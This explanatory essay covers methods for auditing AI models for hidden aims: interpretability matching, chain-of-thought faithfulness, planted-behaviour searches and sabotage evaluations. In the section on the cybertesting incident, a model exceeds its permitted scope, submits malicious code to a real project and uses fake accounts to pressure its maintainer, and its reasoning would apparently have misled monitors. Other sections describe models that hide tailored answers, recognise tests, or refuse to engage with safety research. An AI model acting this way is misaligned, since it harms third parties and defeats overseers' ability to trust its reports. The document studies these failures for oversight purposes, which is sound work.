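The second and third conditions explain why. Every layer still contains enough information to identify the input, so a complicated enough $\varphi$ can compute the algorithm's output and select an internal state that gives that output. The match then comes from $\varphi$ rather than from anything the network does.

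This is a serious problem for anyone looking for intent, because they often have to choose between algorithms with the same outputs. One algorithm might calculate A from past defaults in a neighbourhood, and another from the share of minority residents. If both give the same nine decisions, unrestricted functions can match the network perfectly to either algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in experiments on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to work out who receives an object in a short story. With a complex $\varphi$, the algorithm matched perfectly even when the models were untrained and had random weights. With a linear $\varphi$, a close match appeared only once training had finished.

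Restricting $\varphi$ to linear functions therefore makes a match informative again, but only if networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't for some concepts. An auditor given such a match should ask which functions the researchers allowed and how well the same method scores on an untrained network. Even a sound match identifies only the steps a network takes. A step that checks whether an auditor is watching would be alarming, but someone has to propose that step before anyone can test for it.

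### What models disclose in their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. No theorem guarantees that this text describes what produced the answer, even though it seems to offer a more direct view of the model's aims. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and select the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

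In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures and repeats the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, whose rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an auditor who gets only the answers will miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain, because Young's earlier work on the same cases found that three ways of classifying the texts gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

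A bank's AI system would often get its information from files and databases instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether this affects disclosure. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political ones, and asked about matters such as a local vote on resettling refugees. They counted a case as disclosed only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably increase disclosure.

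*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long attack that way. Written reasoning is therefore useful for catching some kinds of misconduct, but it can also make misconduct look responsible. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude model often departed from a source it was supposed to follow after arguing that the source was misinformation. A monitor without the original instruction would see careful reasoning and could not tell that the model had replaced its task.

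### A coherent rationale for a wrong decision

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested a language model as a fraud investigator on 60 uncertain transactions from an artificial dataset, half of them fraudulent. The language model could see a classifier's score, the five largest SHAP values, information about the accounts, and similar past cases. It had to give a verdict and a written rationale.

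The classifier alone was right in 43 cases, or 71.7 per cent, and the investigator in 39, or 65.0 per cent. Their answers differed in eight cases, and the investigator was wrong in six of them. In one of those six, the classifier gave a fraud probability of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values also pointed towards fraud. The investigator described the score as the strongest evidence but wrongly cleared the transaction because it was closer to a legitimate past case than to a fraudulent one.

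Sharma calls the coherent rationales "a source of misplaced confidence", but this is an interpretation, since the study had no human readers whose confidence could be measured. The sample is too small to show that the investigator was generally worse. If good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a sensible rationale and exact attributions can accompany a wrong decision, but it provides no evidence that the model had a hidden aim.

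### A model that attacked after calling the attack harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a more troubling mismatch when it set Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

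Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With each version, they let the model continue and separately asked it about the attack. After about four edits on average, it answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

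Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but they didn't have enough information about the training to establish this, and much of their evidence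 came from the models' own statements.

The mismatch is better established than its cause. If an auditor had asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable, the model would often have answered correctly, but its answer would have misled the auditor about what it would do. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify it.

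Tests of behaviour also have limits. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5.5 did so in none. Newer Anthropic models also recognised far more often that they were being tested for alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test.

### Searches for planted aims

Auditors have found hidden aims in experiments where researchers planted them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it did so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed.

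Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An automated investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the internals helped with some models but did worse overall.

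A search with that success rate provides only modest reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a search that detects such aims 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.42}{0.10\times0.42+0.90}\approx 4.5\ \text{per cent}$$

The real figure could be higher, because AuditBench measured detection only of behaviours that researchers had deliberately planted, and aims that arise by accident in training may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for reading a model's internals, all of which had helped in earlier searches for planted behaviours. The tools were used to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a behaviour that had arisen naturally, and none did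 better than reading the conversation alone.

Evidence from a model's internals can still help when the auditor knows what to look for. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe did as well as a monitor that read the full text, and after the reasoning was complete, a probe did better than the monitor. But to train the probes, the researchers needed examples in which they knew whether the model had used a hint, and an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such examples.

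A positive finding from any of these methods can be strong evidence if further tests confirm it. A negative finding needs careful wording. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They reported "no confirmed instances" and found that two of the models often refused to engage with the research. The phrase "no confirmed instances" applies only to those tests, so the models could still behave differently elsewhere.
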